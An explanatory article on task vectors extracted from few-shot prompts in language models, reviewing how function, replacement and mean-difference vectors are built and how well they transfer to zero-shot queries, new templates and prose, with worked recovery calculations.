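# Do task vectors extracted from example prompts still work when the prompt format changes?

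## What a task vector is and how a prompt's format can change

A large language model can often pick up a small task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. If the prompt pairs several words with their opposites and ends with a new word, the model will usually continue with the opposite of that word. Researchers call this in-context learning. In 2023 two groups found, independently, that a good part of what the model draws from the examples is present in a single vector inside it. Put that vector into the model while it processes a prompt without examples, and the model will often do the task anyway. A vector of this kind is a task vector. (The phrase has another use, for directions in the space of a model's weights, which is a different subject.)

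The two prompts can have different formats. For example, the first might use question-and-answer labels and the second an ordinary English sentence. Whether the vector still works then depends partly on how researchers make it and how they insert it into the model.

### An antonym prompt, followed through the model

In the prompt `Q: hot A: cold Q: up A: down Q: dark A:`, each label starts a new line. The labels, colons and line breaks are the template, and the other words change from prompt to prompt. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and predicts the token that comes after the last one, here the final colon.

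For each token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters that turns up often in this research, has 28 layers and vectors with 4,096 entries. At the last token, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

The term $m_\ell$ comes from a component that processes each token by itself. The terms $a_{\ell j}$ come from the attention heads, 16 per layer in GPT-J, which bring in information from earlier tokens. A colon carries no information about antonyms, so any information about the task at that position must have come from the examples through the attention heads. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

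Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) began *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* with a simple test. They ran many antonym prompts through GPT-J and averaged the vectors at the last token after a given layer. Then they gave the model a zero-shot query, meaning a prompt with a test word and no examples, such as `Q: big A:`. At the same layer, they added the average to the vector at the last token and let the remaining layers run as usual. With the average from layer 12, GPT-J produced the right antonym for 24.3% of unseen words. That is not a high score, but the query's text contains no indication that the task is to give an antonym.

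Injecting a task vector means adding it to the model's activation at a chosen layer and token, or replacing that activation with it. The extraction format is the format of the prompt that supplied the vector, and the target format is the format of the prompt that receives it. In the antonym test, both formats use the same labels, but the target has no examples. Experimenters usually extract and inject at the last token. For instance, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) takes vectors from the last colon of prompts with eight examples and adds them at the last token of a zero-shot prompt. Results vary a lot with the choice of layer and token, which a later section covers.

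Adding one fixed antonym vector can make a model produce a word's opposite, but the vector can't be a fixed offset between the two words' representations, so the later layers must compute the opposite once the vector is present. Todd and colleagues rule out a fixed offset as follows. Suppose that adding a fixed vector $v$ to the representation of "big" gave the representation of "small". The relation runs both ways, so adding $v$ to "small" would have to give "big". Adding $v$ twice would then lead back to the starting point, which is possible only if $v$ is zero, and then "big" and "small" would have the same representation. The later layers compute the opposite while processing the target prompt's text, which is the basic reason to expect that the prompt's format could matter.

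### Three ways to extract the vector

**Substituting a hidden state.** Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, use a template with arrows. An antonym prompt in this style, of the sort that Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, give as their example, runs "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →". The procedure goes like this:

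1. Write a prompt with the examples, followed by a dummy query: a word that is not the one to be tested.
2. Run the model and copy the vector at the final arrow after layer $L$. Call it $\theta$.
3. Start a new run on the test word and an arrow alone, such as "big →".
4. When this run reaches layer $L$, overwrite the vector at the arrow with $\theta$, and let the later layers finish.

The first prompt uses a dummy query because the first $L$ layers can attend to the query as well as the examples. If the prompt contained the test word instead, $\theta$ might already contain its answer. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query, but this led to poor performance. The second run leaves out the examples so that the later layers can get information about them only through $\theta$. To choose $L$, the experimenters try different layers on a development set and keep the one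 with the best accuracy.

**Summing selected attention heads.** The simple average in the GPT-J test contains everything the model had computed at the colon, including information unrelated to the task. To isolate the part that carries the task, Todd and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible and summed their outputs. They call this sum a function vector.

First they take each head's average output at the last token, over a set $P_t$ of prompts that demonstrate task $t$:

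$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

In their setup $P_t$ holds 100 prompts with ten examples each, and they keep only prompts that the model answers correctly.

Next come the shuffled-label prompts. These have the same template and the same number of examples, but with the outputs dealt out at random, so that "hot" might stand with "down" and "up" with "cold". The model now has trouble inferring the task. The experimenters run it on such a prompt $\tilde p$, replace one head's output with its average from the correct prompts, and measure how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rises. That rise is the head's causal indirect effect:

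$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f\big(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}\big)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

where $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability that the model assigns to $y$. If "light" has a probability of 10% after the shuffled prompt and 13% once the head has its proper output back, the head scores 0.03. Averaging over 25 shuffled prompts per task, and then over all the tasks, gives the average indirect effect:

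$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{mean}}\;\Big[\;\underset{\text{shuffled prompts}}{\text{mean}}\;\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p)\Big]$$

The heads with the highest averages form a set $\mathcal A$: ten heads out of 448 in GPT-J, and up to 100 in the largest model of the study. The function vector for a task is the sum of their average outputs on that task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

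Todd and colleagues then add $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token, by default at a layer about a third of the way through the model.

Every task uses the same heads, and only their average outputs differ. The shuffled prompts also keep the format fixed, so a head isn't chosen for supplying the format alone. But the shuffling affects only the choice of heads. No later step removes format information from their outputs, so if a head carries both the task and the format, both go into the sum. Shuffling also doesn't fully remove the task. Todd and colleagues acknowledge that a model can guess some tasks from wrong labels; for example, a list of countries with the wrong capitals still shows that the answers are capitals.

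**Subtracting averages.** The mean-difference vector needs no search over heads. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, computes it at the last token, separately for each task $t$, template $k$ and layer $\ell$:

$$v_{t,k,\ell} = \mathbb E\big[h_\ell^{\text{with examples}}\big] - \mathbb E\big[h_\ell^{\text{without examples}}\big]$$

The first average runs over 15 prompts with correct examples and the second over 15 zero-shot prompts. Nadaf adds the result to the last token's residual stream after multiplying it by an injection strength, and tries strengths from 0.5 to 5. (He calls these vectors function vectors too, though no head selection takes place. The difference in method is large enough that the two need separate names.)

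The subtraction should cancel whatever the end of the template contributes by itself, since that text occurs in both sets of prompts. It cannot cancel the effect of having examples, because several question-and-answer pairs show a repeating pattern and a typical kind of output that a zero-shot prompt lacks. A mean-difference vector can therefore retain some of the extraction format. Using shuffled-label prompts as the baseline instead of zero-shot prompts would leave less of it.

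A fourth kind of vector, the concept vector, is the sum of the outputs of attention heads that represent a relation similarly across prompt formats.

### Replacing and adding

Hendel's method replaces an activation and the other two add to one. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, put both kinds of injection into a single formula:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow \alpha h_\ell + \lambda v$$

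With $\alpha = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, the vector replaces the old activation. With $\alpha = 1$, the old activation stays and the vector is added to it with strength $\lambda$.

| Method | What the experimenter records | Comparison prompts | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendel and colleagues | The full activation at the final arrow, after a dummy query | None | Replaces |
| Function vector (Todd and colleagues) | Average outputs of selected heads, summed | Shuffled labels, used only to choose the heads | Adds |
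| Mean-difference vector (Nadaf) | Average activation with examples, minus the average without | Zero-shot prompts | Adds, at a tuned strength |

Replacement and addition have different effects when the formats differ. Replacement discards everything the model has computed at the target's last token by that layer. Hendel and colleagues remark that this token could be anything, because the vector overwrites it. The later layers can still read the earlier tokens of the target prompt, including the test word, but the last position now holds an activation from the extraction format, including any trace of that format. Addition keeps the target's own activation and adds the vector to it. This preserves what the model has computed about the new format, but the two parts may favour different outputs. A sum over a few heads can also be small compared with the full residual stream, which is why Da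 Silva and colleagues added the multiplier $\lambda$ to function vectors, which were originally used at a strength of one.

### How the format can change

"Format" covers many changes, from a missing colon to a new language. The table lists them from most to least similar to the antonym prompt above. This order is a judgement rather than a measurement. The examples use the test word "big".

| Change | Example of the changed prompt | Does the expected next token change? |
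|---|---|---|
| No examples | `Q: big A:` | No |
| New delimiters | `big →` or `input: big output:` | No, apart from spacing |
| Prose | `The word "big", means` | Not the word itself, but it may come a few tokens later |
| Another language | The same task with French words: `grand →` | Yes, to a French word |
| Multiple choice | The word with lettered options in brackets | Yes, to an opening bracket or a letter |
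| Instruction | `Give the opposite of the word. Q: big A:` | No |
| Chat template | The query inside role markers for user and assistant | Not the word itself, but the reply may open with other words |

Todd and colleagues tested the first three of these and reported that function vectors work in all of them. Their alternative templates mostly use neutral labels such as "input" and "output". Nadaf uses eight templates per task in four styles, and each contains a word that points to the task. For antonyms, they include "The opposite of {X} is", "antonym({X}) =" and "What is the antonym of {X}?". A model might well answer such a query without examples or injection, so high accuracy after injection is weaker evidence that the vector works than it would be with `Q: big A:`.

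When the prompt is a prose sentence, the model may write other tokens before the answer. For example, it may continue `The word "big", means` with a quotation mark before it gets to "small". Todd and colleagues therefore use a looser test for prose, letting the model write five tokens and searching them for the right answer, whereas in their zero-shot tests the first token must be correct.

Translation and multiple choice are harder cases because they change the correct output. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) presents the same relations as open questions in English, as open questions in French or Spanish, and as multiple choice in English. Answers to the multiple-choice prompts begin with an opening bracket, so a vector extracted from those prompts may make a bracket more likely, an effect Opiełka and colleagues observed with function vectors. If the vector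 is then applied to an open English question that asks for an antonym, the bracket counts as a failure, even though the vector may have encoded the antonym relation as well as the output format. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this case from one in which the vector encoded nothing about antonyms. Multiple choice also changes the task, because the model has to pick the antonym from a list instead of producing it.

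Replacing the examples in a prompt with a written instruction completely changes the source of the task information but can leave the answer the same. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compares a series of country-and-capital pairs with the instruction "Map a country to its capital city". The two prompts share only the final query. This change is more interesting in the prompt the vector is extracted from than in the target prompt, where an instruction would already specify the task and leave the vector little to add.

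A chat template changes where the vector is injected as well as the surrounding text. It wraps each turn in special tokens, and the prompt typically ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. If the experimenter injects at the last token, a vector extracted at the colon of a plain question-and-answer prompt is injected at that marker instead. Chat models also tend to answer in full sentences, so a scorer that checks only the first token may mark a good answer wrong.

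### Recovered performance

An accuracy after injection means little by itself. 45% would be impressive in a format where the model scores 5% without help, and worthless in one where it scores 45% anyway. A fair comparison needs three numbers, all from the same target format: accuracy on zero-shot queries, accuracy on those queries after injection, and few-shot accuracy, which is what the model achieves with real examples in the prompt. Recovered performance is then

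$$R = \frac{\text{injected} - \text{zero-shot}}{\text{few-shot} - \text{zero-shot}}$$

If accuracy is 5% zero-shot, 45% with injection and 85% few-shot, injection gains 40 of the 80 points that real examples gain, so recovered performance is 50%. A value of zero means injection did not change accuracy, and a negative value means it lowered accuracy.

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses the same two reference points less formally, counting a task vector as successfully formed if its accuracy is close to few-shot accuracy and above zero-shot accuracy. Hendel and colleagues publish zero-shot, few-shot and post-injection accuracy for each task, so recovery can be calculated from their results. On antonyms, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scores 19% with no examples, 74% after injection and 80% with examples, for a recovery of 90%. The 7-billion-parameter version goes from 33%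 to 74% after injection, compared with 70% with examples. Its recovery is 111%, so few-shot accuracy is not a strict upper limit.

The recovery measure is unreliable when examples barely improve accuracy. On the task of picking the first item from a list, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA scores 96% zero-shot, 98% after injection and 100% few-shot. Recovery is 50%, but a two-point change in the accuracy after injection would make it 0% or 100%. In such cases, it's better to report the three accuracies without the ratio.

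The few-shot accuracy must come from the target format, because a model may do worse in that format even with real examples. Suppose that ten examples bring a model to 85% in the question-and-answer format but only to 55% in multiple choice, and that a vector from the first format raises multiple-choice accuracy from 5% to 45%. The vector then recovers 80% of the gain that real examples give in multiple choice. If we compared it with the 85% instead, it would seem to recover only half of the possible gain, but part of that shortfall would come from the model's weakness at multiple choice, which real examples couldn't fix either.

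The zero-shot accuracy also has to be measured in the target format, for the same reason. With two options per question, guessing gives about 50%. If injecting the vector raises the model's accuracy to 60% and real examples raise it to 90%, the vector has recovered a quarter of the gain. Using the 5% zero-shot accuracy from open questions instead would put the recovered share at 65%.

Published studies use other measures, so their percentages can't be compared directly with this one. Da Silva and colleagues divide the accuracy after injection by the accuracy with five examples, without subtracting the accuracy the model has with no injection. In the worked case that gives 53%, close to the 50% above, but an injection with no effect would still score 6%, and on the list task it would score 96%. Todd and colleagues keep only the test words that the model gets right with ten examples. This guarantees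 a few-shot accuracy of 100%, but only in the format those ten-example prompts use. If the vector does worse in another format, the filtered score can't show whether the vector failed or the model would also have done worse with real examples.

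## Injection into bare queries, new templates and ordinary prose

The belief that task vectors work across formats goes back to Todd and colleagues, who describe function vectors as "remarkably robust" and, on the paper's project page, explicitly extend the claim to natural text. The vectors had large effects in bare queries, new templates and English sentences, but the size of the effect varied a great deal. Todd and colleagues also scored the sentences by a more lenient rule than the other prompts.

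### Zero-shot queries and shuffled labels

The main comparison covers the open models GPT-J, GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) and the largest version of Llama 2 (70 billion). The six tasks are giving a word's antonym, capitalising its first letter, naming a country's capital, translating an English word into French, putting a verb into the past tense and making a noun plural. Todd and colleagues add the vectors about a third of the way through each model, at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J, 15 of 44 in GPT-NeoX and 26 of 80 in Llama 2.

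They test the vectors on zero-shot queries and shuffled-label prompts. They keep only queries that the model answers correctly after ten proper examples, so few-shot accuracy is 100% and the recovered performance is easy to calculate. For shuffled-label prompts, the calculation here uses the accuracy on those prompts without the vector as the baseline.

| Model | Shuffled labels, without → with vector | Recovered | Zero-shot, without → with vector | Recovered |
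|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% → 90.8% | 85% | 5.5% → 57.5% | 55% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% → 90.7% | 86% | 6.7% → 57.1% | 54% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% → 96.5% | 93% | 8.2% → 83.8% | 82% |

Zero-shot queries are harder than shuffled-label prompts because they have no examples to show what kind of answer is expected. The gap is especially clear for the plain average of last-token activations, which Todd and colleagues include for comparison. This average raises GPT-J's score to 79.5% on shuffled-label prompts but only to 9.5% on zero-shot queries. A good score on shuffled-label prompts is therefore weak evidence that a vector will work in a prompt with no examples.

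Scores also vary widely between tasks. GPT-J's average zero-shot score of 57.5% has a standard deviation of 27.6 points. Random seeds can't account for much of this, because elsewhere in the paper the zero-shot scores for single tasks vary by only one to six points between seeds. Those scores are 83.2% for capitals, 70.5% for capitalisation, 48.2% for antonyms, 47.0% for plurals, 44.7% for French and 19.7% for the past tense. (They average 52%, slightly below the main figure, so they probably come from a separate run.) GPT-J gets all the past-tense verbs right with ten examples, but only about one in five with the vector. Both of the larger models also do relatively poorly on translation into French.

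Todd and colleagues also tried 34 further tasks. Some need factual knowledge, such as naming the company behind a product. In many others the answer is already in the prompt, such as picking the animal from a list of objects or finding the person's name in a sentence. With the vector, GPT-J averages 80.4% on shuffled-label prompts and 46.1% on zero-shot queries, and Llama 2 70B averages 93.5% and 74.2%. These averages are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't put matching averages without the vector beside them, and a model that copies a random word from a list of three would already be right a third of the time.

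In GPT-J, the vector also had little effect on zero-shot queries for four tasks: putting a word's first letter in lower case, naming an athlete's sport, giving a synonym and classifying the sentiment of a film review. Todd and colleagues left out tasks on which the model did poorly even with real examples. That is reasonable for a study of what vectors can transmit, but it means the averages cover only tasks the model already handled well.

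The filter on individual queries seems to matter less. When Todd and colleagues scored GPT-J on all zero-shot queries, including those it gets wrong when given ten examples, accuracy dropped only slightly, and only on a few tasks.

### Twenty new templates

In the experiments so far, the extraction and target prompts used the same labels. To test different labels, Todd and colleagues took vectors extracted with the question-and-answer template and injected them into GPT-J prompts written in 20 other templates. Four of these spell out "question" and "answer", and five use "input" and "output" or "In" and "Out". The rest use x and y, A and B, "text" and "label", the notation f(x), an arrow or just a colon. Some of the 20 differ from one another only in spacing or line breaks.

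None of the templates describes the task, but the test is still mild because 18 of the 20 end in a colon, like the original. The vector therefore nearly always enters the model at the same punctuation mark it came from.

| GPT-J, average over six tasks | Original template | 20 new templates |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, no vector | 39.1 ± 22.3% | 32.3 ± 12.8% |
| Shuffled labels, with vector | 90.8 ± 5.6% | 76.2 ± 13.8% |
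| Zero-shot, no vector | 5.5 ± 7.4% | 6.2 ± 4.3% |
| Zero-shot, with vector | 57.5 ± 27.6% | 40.0 ± 16.7% |

Todd and colleagues call the results in the new templates similar to those in the original one, "despite higher variance". That is defensible for shuffled labels, where the vector adds 44 points in the new templates and 52 in the original, but too generous for zero-shot queries, where it adds 34 points instead of 52 and so loses about a third of its effect. Variance is higher only for shuffled labels, where the standard deviation rises from 5.6 to 13.8 points. For zero-shot queries it falls from 27.6 to 16.7.

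The 17.5-point drop should be measured on each task separately, because the same six tasks appear in both columns, but Todd and colleagues publish only the averages. The drop is small next to the standard deviations, but in the original template these mostly reflect how much easier some tasks are than others.

A better defence of the vector is that GPT-J itself may be worse in the new templates, where the filter doesn't guarantee its accuracy. The vector would recover the same 55% of the gain there as in the original template if GPT-J's few-shot accuracy in the new templates were about 68%. Todd and colleagues don't report that accuracy, but it is probably higher, because GPT-J already reaches 76.2% in these templates with ten wrongly labelled examples and the vector, and ten correct examples should do at least as well. If few-shot accuracy is between 76% and 100%, the vector recovers between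 36% and 48% of the gain on zero-shot queries. So the model's own weakness may explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it.

The paper lists all 20 templates but gives no accuracy for any single one, so the average of 40.0% could come from a uniform decline or from a few templates in which the vector hardly works. The two templates that use "A:" for the input and "B:" for the output may be among the worst, since "A:" marks the answer in the extraction prompts.

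### Ordinary sentences

The prose experiment uses the prompts least like the extraction format. Todd and colleagues put a test word into an English sentence and let GPT-J continue it, with the vector added at layer 9. The table below shows four of their five antonym prompts in full. The other is a short story in which the narrator finds the word in a book and looks it up in a dictionary, and it ends just before the definition. They used the same five prompts for four other tasks. For comparison, the last row gives the accuracy of the same kind of vector on zero-shot queries.

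| Prompt (GPT-J with vector) | Antonym | Capitalise | French | Past tense | Plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `The word "x", means` | 55.2% | 94.3% | 51.2% | 49.3% | 82.9% |
| `When I think of the word "x", it usually means` | 67.7% | 84.5% | 41.7% | 67.2% | 72.2% |
| `When I think of x, I usually` | 61.1% | 76.1% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 36.0% |
| The dictionary story | 46.0% | 97.8% | 45.6% | 55.8% | 81.1% |
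| `The word x can be understood as a synonym for` | 52.7% | 81.5% | 44.2% | 57.2% | 77.0% |
| Average of the five prompts | 56.5% | 86.8% | 40.3% | 49.1% | 69.8% |
| Zero-shot query | 48.2% | 70.5% | 44.7% | 19.7% | 47.0% |

Without the vector, GPT-J produces the antonym at most 2.7% of the time, the French word, past tense or plural less than 1% of the time, and the capitalised word 4% to 13% of the time. The sentences don't require these answers, and a definition is a good continuation of `The word "x", means`, so the low baselines don't show that GPT-J is bad at the tasks. With the antonym vector, GPT-J writes that "limitless" means "finite" and, in the dictionary story, that "marriage" means "divorce".

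The prompt about synonyms is the most interesting because it asks for the opposite of what the vector encodes. Without the vector, GPT-J gives "wrong" as a synonym for "erroneous". With the vector it gives "correct", and for "injure" it gives "heal". It produces the antonym for 52.7% of the test words, within the range of the other prompts, although the result varies more between seeds (a standard deviation of 11 points, compared with 2 to 5 for the others). So the vector can supply the task when the prompt leaves it open, and about half the time it also changes the answer when the prompt names the opposite task.

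The country-capital task needed different sentences, and Todd and colleagues used three, with a country in place of `x`. After `A couple of years ago I visited x, and`, GPT-J names the capital in 3.9% of cases without the vector and 56.7% with it. After `If you ever travel to x, you have to visit`, the figures are 23.2% and 70.4%, and after `When you think of x,` they are 7.4% and 72.4%. Here the completions still make sense with the vector added. For example, GPT-J puts the traveller who visited Belarus in Minsk and the one who visited Italy in Rome.

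### How to score free text

Todd and colleagues describe prose performance as on par with the zero-shot results, but the prose averages are higher for four of the five tasks in the table. For the past tense, the vector scores 49.1% in sentences that look nothing like its extraction prompts and 19.7% in a query with the same labels as those prompts. The two tests probably measure different things, since it would be strange if a vector worked better the less the target looked like its source.

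The prose test gives the model several chances to answer, because a correct answer anywhere in the first five tokens counts (ten for capitals), whereas on a zero-shot query only the very next token does. Todd and colleagues also add the vector again at each newly generated token, instead of only once at the end of the prompt, so it influences every one of those chances.

Scoring prose requires some tolerance of this kind, because other tokens may come before the answer, but a text search can count wrong answers as correct. If GPT-J wrote that "big" means "not small", the search would find "small" and count an antonym, even though the sentence is a correct definition. The low baselines show that GPT-J rarely does this without the vector, so the search alone can't explain scores of 50% or more. How many successes depend on the repeated injection is still unclear. Testing this would require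 injecting the vector only at the prompt's last token and scoring the text in the same way, and Todd and colleagues don't report such a test.

The repeated injection also makes one of their observations harder to interpret. With the English-to-French vector, GPT-J sometimes gives the French word and then continues the sentence in French. Todd and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector has captured more than the single-word task in its examples. It may have, but they add the vector again at each step of that sentence, and the French words already generated make more French likely. Injecting the vector only once would separate these causes too.

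The five prose prompts share a scoring rule, so comparing them avoids this problem, and their wording matters a lot. The past-tense vector scores 67.2% after `When I think of the word "x", it usually means` and 16.1% after `When I think of x, I usually`. The second prompt also has the lowest score for French, plurals and capitalisation. It lacks quotation marks and the phrase "the word", so GPT-J may treat x as a thing to think about instead of a word to transform. The grammar also calls for a verb next, which leaves fewer of the five tokens for the answer. But the same prompt gives the second-best score for antonyms, so neither explanation can be complete. A 51-point fall between two similar English sentences fits poorly with a general claim of robustness, even though every score in the table is far above its baseline.

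### Correct answers and the wrong task

A vector could raise accuracy without representing the intended task. For example, a vector for capitals might only make the names of all capital cities more likely, and GPT-J's own associations might then be enough to single out Minsk in a sentence about Belarus. A result from Todd and colleagues gives this possibility some support. When they converted the capitals vector directly into token probabilities, as the model does with its final activation, the top five tokens were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid.

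They then tested the idea by constructing artificial vectors that favour the same 100 top tokens to the same degree. On zero-shot queries, the artificial capitals vector scored 58.1%, against 83.2% for the original. A preference for the right kind of output may therefore account for a good part of the effect for capitals, but it accounts for very little for antonyms, where the artificial vector scored 4.8% and the original 48.2%. Scores for French and capitalisation dropped in a similar way. (Vectors that matched the probabilities of all 50,000 tokens did much better on these three tasks, but this result is less informative because so many constraints nearly determine the direction of a vector with 4,096 entries.) The antonym results in prose are therefore stronger evidence than the capitals results, although the capitals completions read more naturally.

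The forum post *The Imposters Among Us* describes task vectors that passed the usual checks but encoded the wrong task. The intended task was to shift a month by k months, on the small model Llama-3.2-3B, but the prompts used to extract the vectors contained too few different months. Injecting the vectors tripled zero-shot accuracy, and vectors from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. However, they made the model name a month next to the one in the query, whatever k was. A neighbouring month is sometimes the right answer, which is enough to triple a low score. Catching the error requires looking at the model's wrong answers.

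The same worry applies to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026), which takes function vectors beyond single words. Yanaka and Yamamoto used sentences from online reviews, with GPT-J and the newer Qwen3-4B. In one task the model had to extract the negation itself ("not", "no" or "n't"), and in the other it had to identify the negation's scope, the part of the sentence it affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often". The model had to copy the words out, put brackets around them or give only the last one. Yanaka and Yamamoto tested both function vectors and Hendel's replacement vectors. They used the same filter as Todd and colleagues, so a score of 100% would match the model's performance with ten real examples.

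For extracting the negation, injection at the best layers reached about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. Yanaka and Yamamoto conclude that a faithful vector forms for this task, as it does for antonyms. Their baseline gives some reason for doubt, because a program that always answers "not" would be right for 64.7% of the sentences, slightly more than GPT-J (62.0%) or Qwen3-4B (64.3%) with ten examples. The sentences that pass the filter may therefore be largely ones where the answer is "not", and a vector that only made "not" more likely would do very well on those. Separate scores for "no" and "n't" would settle this, but Yanaka and Yamamoto don't give them.

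Scope was much harder, with accuracy after injection ranging from 0% to 50% depending on the model, the vector and the form of the answer. The models' limits can't fully explain this, because the filter removes every sentence that the model gets wrong with examples. Qwen3-4B identifies the scope correctly in 76.0% of sentences when it copies out the words and in 69.8% when it adds brackets, so there were many correct answers for a vector to reproduce.

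Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the weak effect may come from outputs of several tokens or from the models' poor handling of scope. The answer format could also matter, since bracketing a phrase means copying the whole sentence and inserting two marks correctly. Replacement vectors did better than function vectors on scope in both models. The study shows that a vector can lose most of its effect on a zero-shot query when the inputs are sentences and the answers are longer than a word, and neither condition arises in Todd and colleagues' six main tasks. The template stayed the same throughout, so the study doesn't directly test transfer between formats.

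### Replications on newer models

Other researchers have repeated the zero-shot test on recent models with mixed results. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, function vectors raise zero-shot accuracy in Qwen3 models, which agrees with Yanaka and Yamamoto's antonym results for Qwen3-4B. In the same experiments, function vectors didn't work at all on zero-shot queries in Google's Gemma 3. The paper tentatively attributes this to Gemma 3's residual stream, which grows larger from layer to layer, so a function vector of fixed size has less and less influence on it. Injecting the vector at greater strength might solve the problem, which would mean that the fault lies in the injection method and not in the task representation.

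Neither study includes the prose test. Todd and colleagues report results for prose and the 20 new templates only for GPT-J, a model from 2021. A newer model might follow the wording of a sentence more closely, which could weaken the effect of an antonym vector in a prompt that calls for a synonym. But the effect could also be stronger in a more capable model, since Llama 2 70B had the highest zero-shot scores of the three models in the main comparison.

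## Transfer tested between every pair of templates

Todd and colleagues extracted the vectors for their template tests from a single question-and-answer template, so the results don't show whether vectors from other templates would work better or worse. Nadaf wrote eight templates for each of 12 tasks, extracted a mean-difference vector from each template, and injected each vector into all eight of that task's templates. He tested six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and some of its numbers contradict one another.

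### Eight templates and 56 directions

The table lists the antonym templates, with `x` for the test word. The last column gives same-template accuracy in the base version of Llama.

| Style | Template | Same-template accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | `The opposite of x is` | 90% |
| Natural | `x has the opposite meaning of` | 10% |
| Symbolic | `antonym(x) =` | 60% |
| Symbolic | `opposite: x →` | 88% |
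| Question | `What is the antonym of x?` | 76% |
| Question | `What word means the opposite of x?` | 86% |
| Formal | `Antonym relation: x maps to` | 88% |
| Formal | `Given the word x, the antonym is` | 92% |

Each task has eight templates, and a vector extracted from one is tested on the task's other seven, which gives 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs. Order matters because moving a vector from a question to a sentence is a different test from the reverse. Twelve tasks give 672 pairs per model, and six models give 4,032 in total.

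Besides antonyms, the tasks are synonyms, the category of a thing, capital cities, English-to-Spanish translation, the typical colour of an object, past tenses, plurals, writing a word in upper case, naming its first letter, spelling it backwards and reversing a phrase's sentiment. Each extraction prompt has five examples, and Nadaf tests every vector on 50 zero-shot queries per template. On most tasks, the model writes up to five tokens, and its answer counts as correct if the right word appears anywhere in them.

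Each accuracy Nadaf reports is the best from a search over layers and injection strengths. He describes no separate prompts for choosing the setting, so he apparently chose it using the same 50 queries that he used to compute the score. This makes the scores too high, because the best of many noisy results is partly luck. If the true accuracy were 50% at every setting, a score from 50 queries would have a standard error of 7 points, and the best of 128 independent scores (eight strengths at 16 layers) would be about 18 points too high on average. The real inflation must be smaller, since neighbouring layers and similar strengths give similar results.

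Same-template and cross-template scores share this inflation, so the gap between them is more reliable than either score alone. But a high cross-template score shows only that some setting works, and a setting tuned on one template might still fail on another. Nadaf also reports that, in all six models, injection almost never lowered a task's average accuracy below the zero-shot level. The search explains this result and would produce it almost automatically, because it can select a weak injection at a harmless layer.

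### Accuracy at home and elsewhere

The next table shows results for the base version of Llama. The recovered shares are calculated from the other four columns, assuming that the zero-shot and five-example scores are averages over the same eight templates as the rest.

| Task | Zero-shot | Five examples | Same-template | Cross-template | Recovered, same | Recovered, cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
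| Plural | 45% | 88% | 84.5% | 88.7% | 92% | 102% |
| Past tense | 50% | 96% | 89.2% | 79.3% | 85% | 64% |
| Antonym | 46% | 76% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 93% | 95% |
| Capital | 8% | 84% | 66.5% | 63.2% | 77% | 73% |
| English to Spanish | 56% | 86% | 83.3% | 65.6% | 91% | 32% |
| Upper case | 7% | 86% | 41.3% | 34.8% | 43% | 35% |
| Synonym | 20% | 58% | 35.7% | 31.6% | 41% | 31% |
| Colour | 3% | 49% | 35.7% | 36.5% | 71% | 73% |
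| First letter | 17% | 26% | 35.7% | 34.0% | – | – |

Nadaf concludes that transfer to a new template "barely degrades" performance, which is a fair description for plurals, antonyms, capitals and colours. Task vectors for synonyms and upper case do poorly in new templates, but they also do poorly in the templates they were extracted from, so the change of template explains little of the failure.

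Spanish is the clear exception. Llama reaches 65.6% accuracy with the Spanish vector across templates, but it already translates 56% of the words correctly without the vector because the prompt asks for Spanish. The vector adds 27 points in its own template and fewer than 10 in the others, so it loses about two thirds of its effect. With the past-tense vector, accuracy drops by only 10 points, but that is about a quarter of the vector's effect.

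The table gives no recovered share for the first-letter task because five real examples barely help Llama. The scores are also doubtful, because the model writes up to three tokens and its answer counts as correct if the right letter appears anywhere in them. Under the rule as Nadaf describes it, a model that simply repeated the word would pass.

Three of the 12 tasks are missing because Nadaf leaves out those with an average same-template accuracy of 10% or less. For base Llama, the excluded tasks are categories (8.5%), opposite sentiment (6.8%) and backward spelling (2.8%). These low scores may reflect the model's ability at the task rather than a problem with the vector. On categories, Llama is right only 9% of the time even with five real examples, whereas base Gemma is right 92% of the time with examples and 90.2% with the vector.

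In the other models, average accuracy falls by between 1.9 points (instruction-tuned Gemma) and 5.8 points (base Mistral) when the template changes. Gemma's accuracy on plurals hardly changes, staying at or above 99.4% in new templates. The Mistral results call for more caution, because the base model names only 18% of capitals even with five examples, while Llama names 84% and Gemma 100%. Mistral is not weak enough to explain that gap, so there may be a problem with its prompts or scoring.

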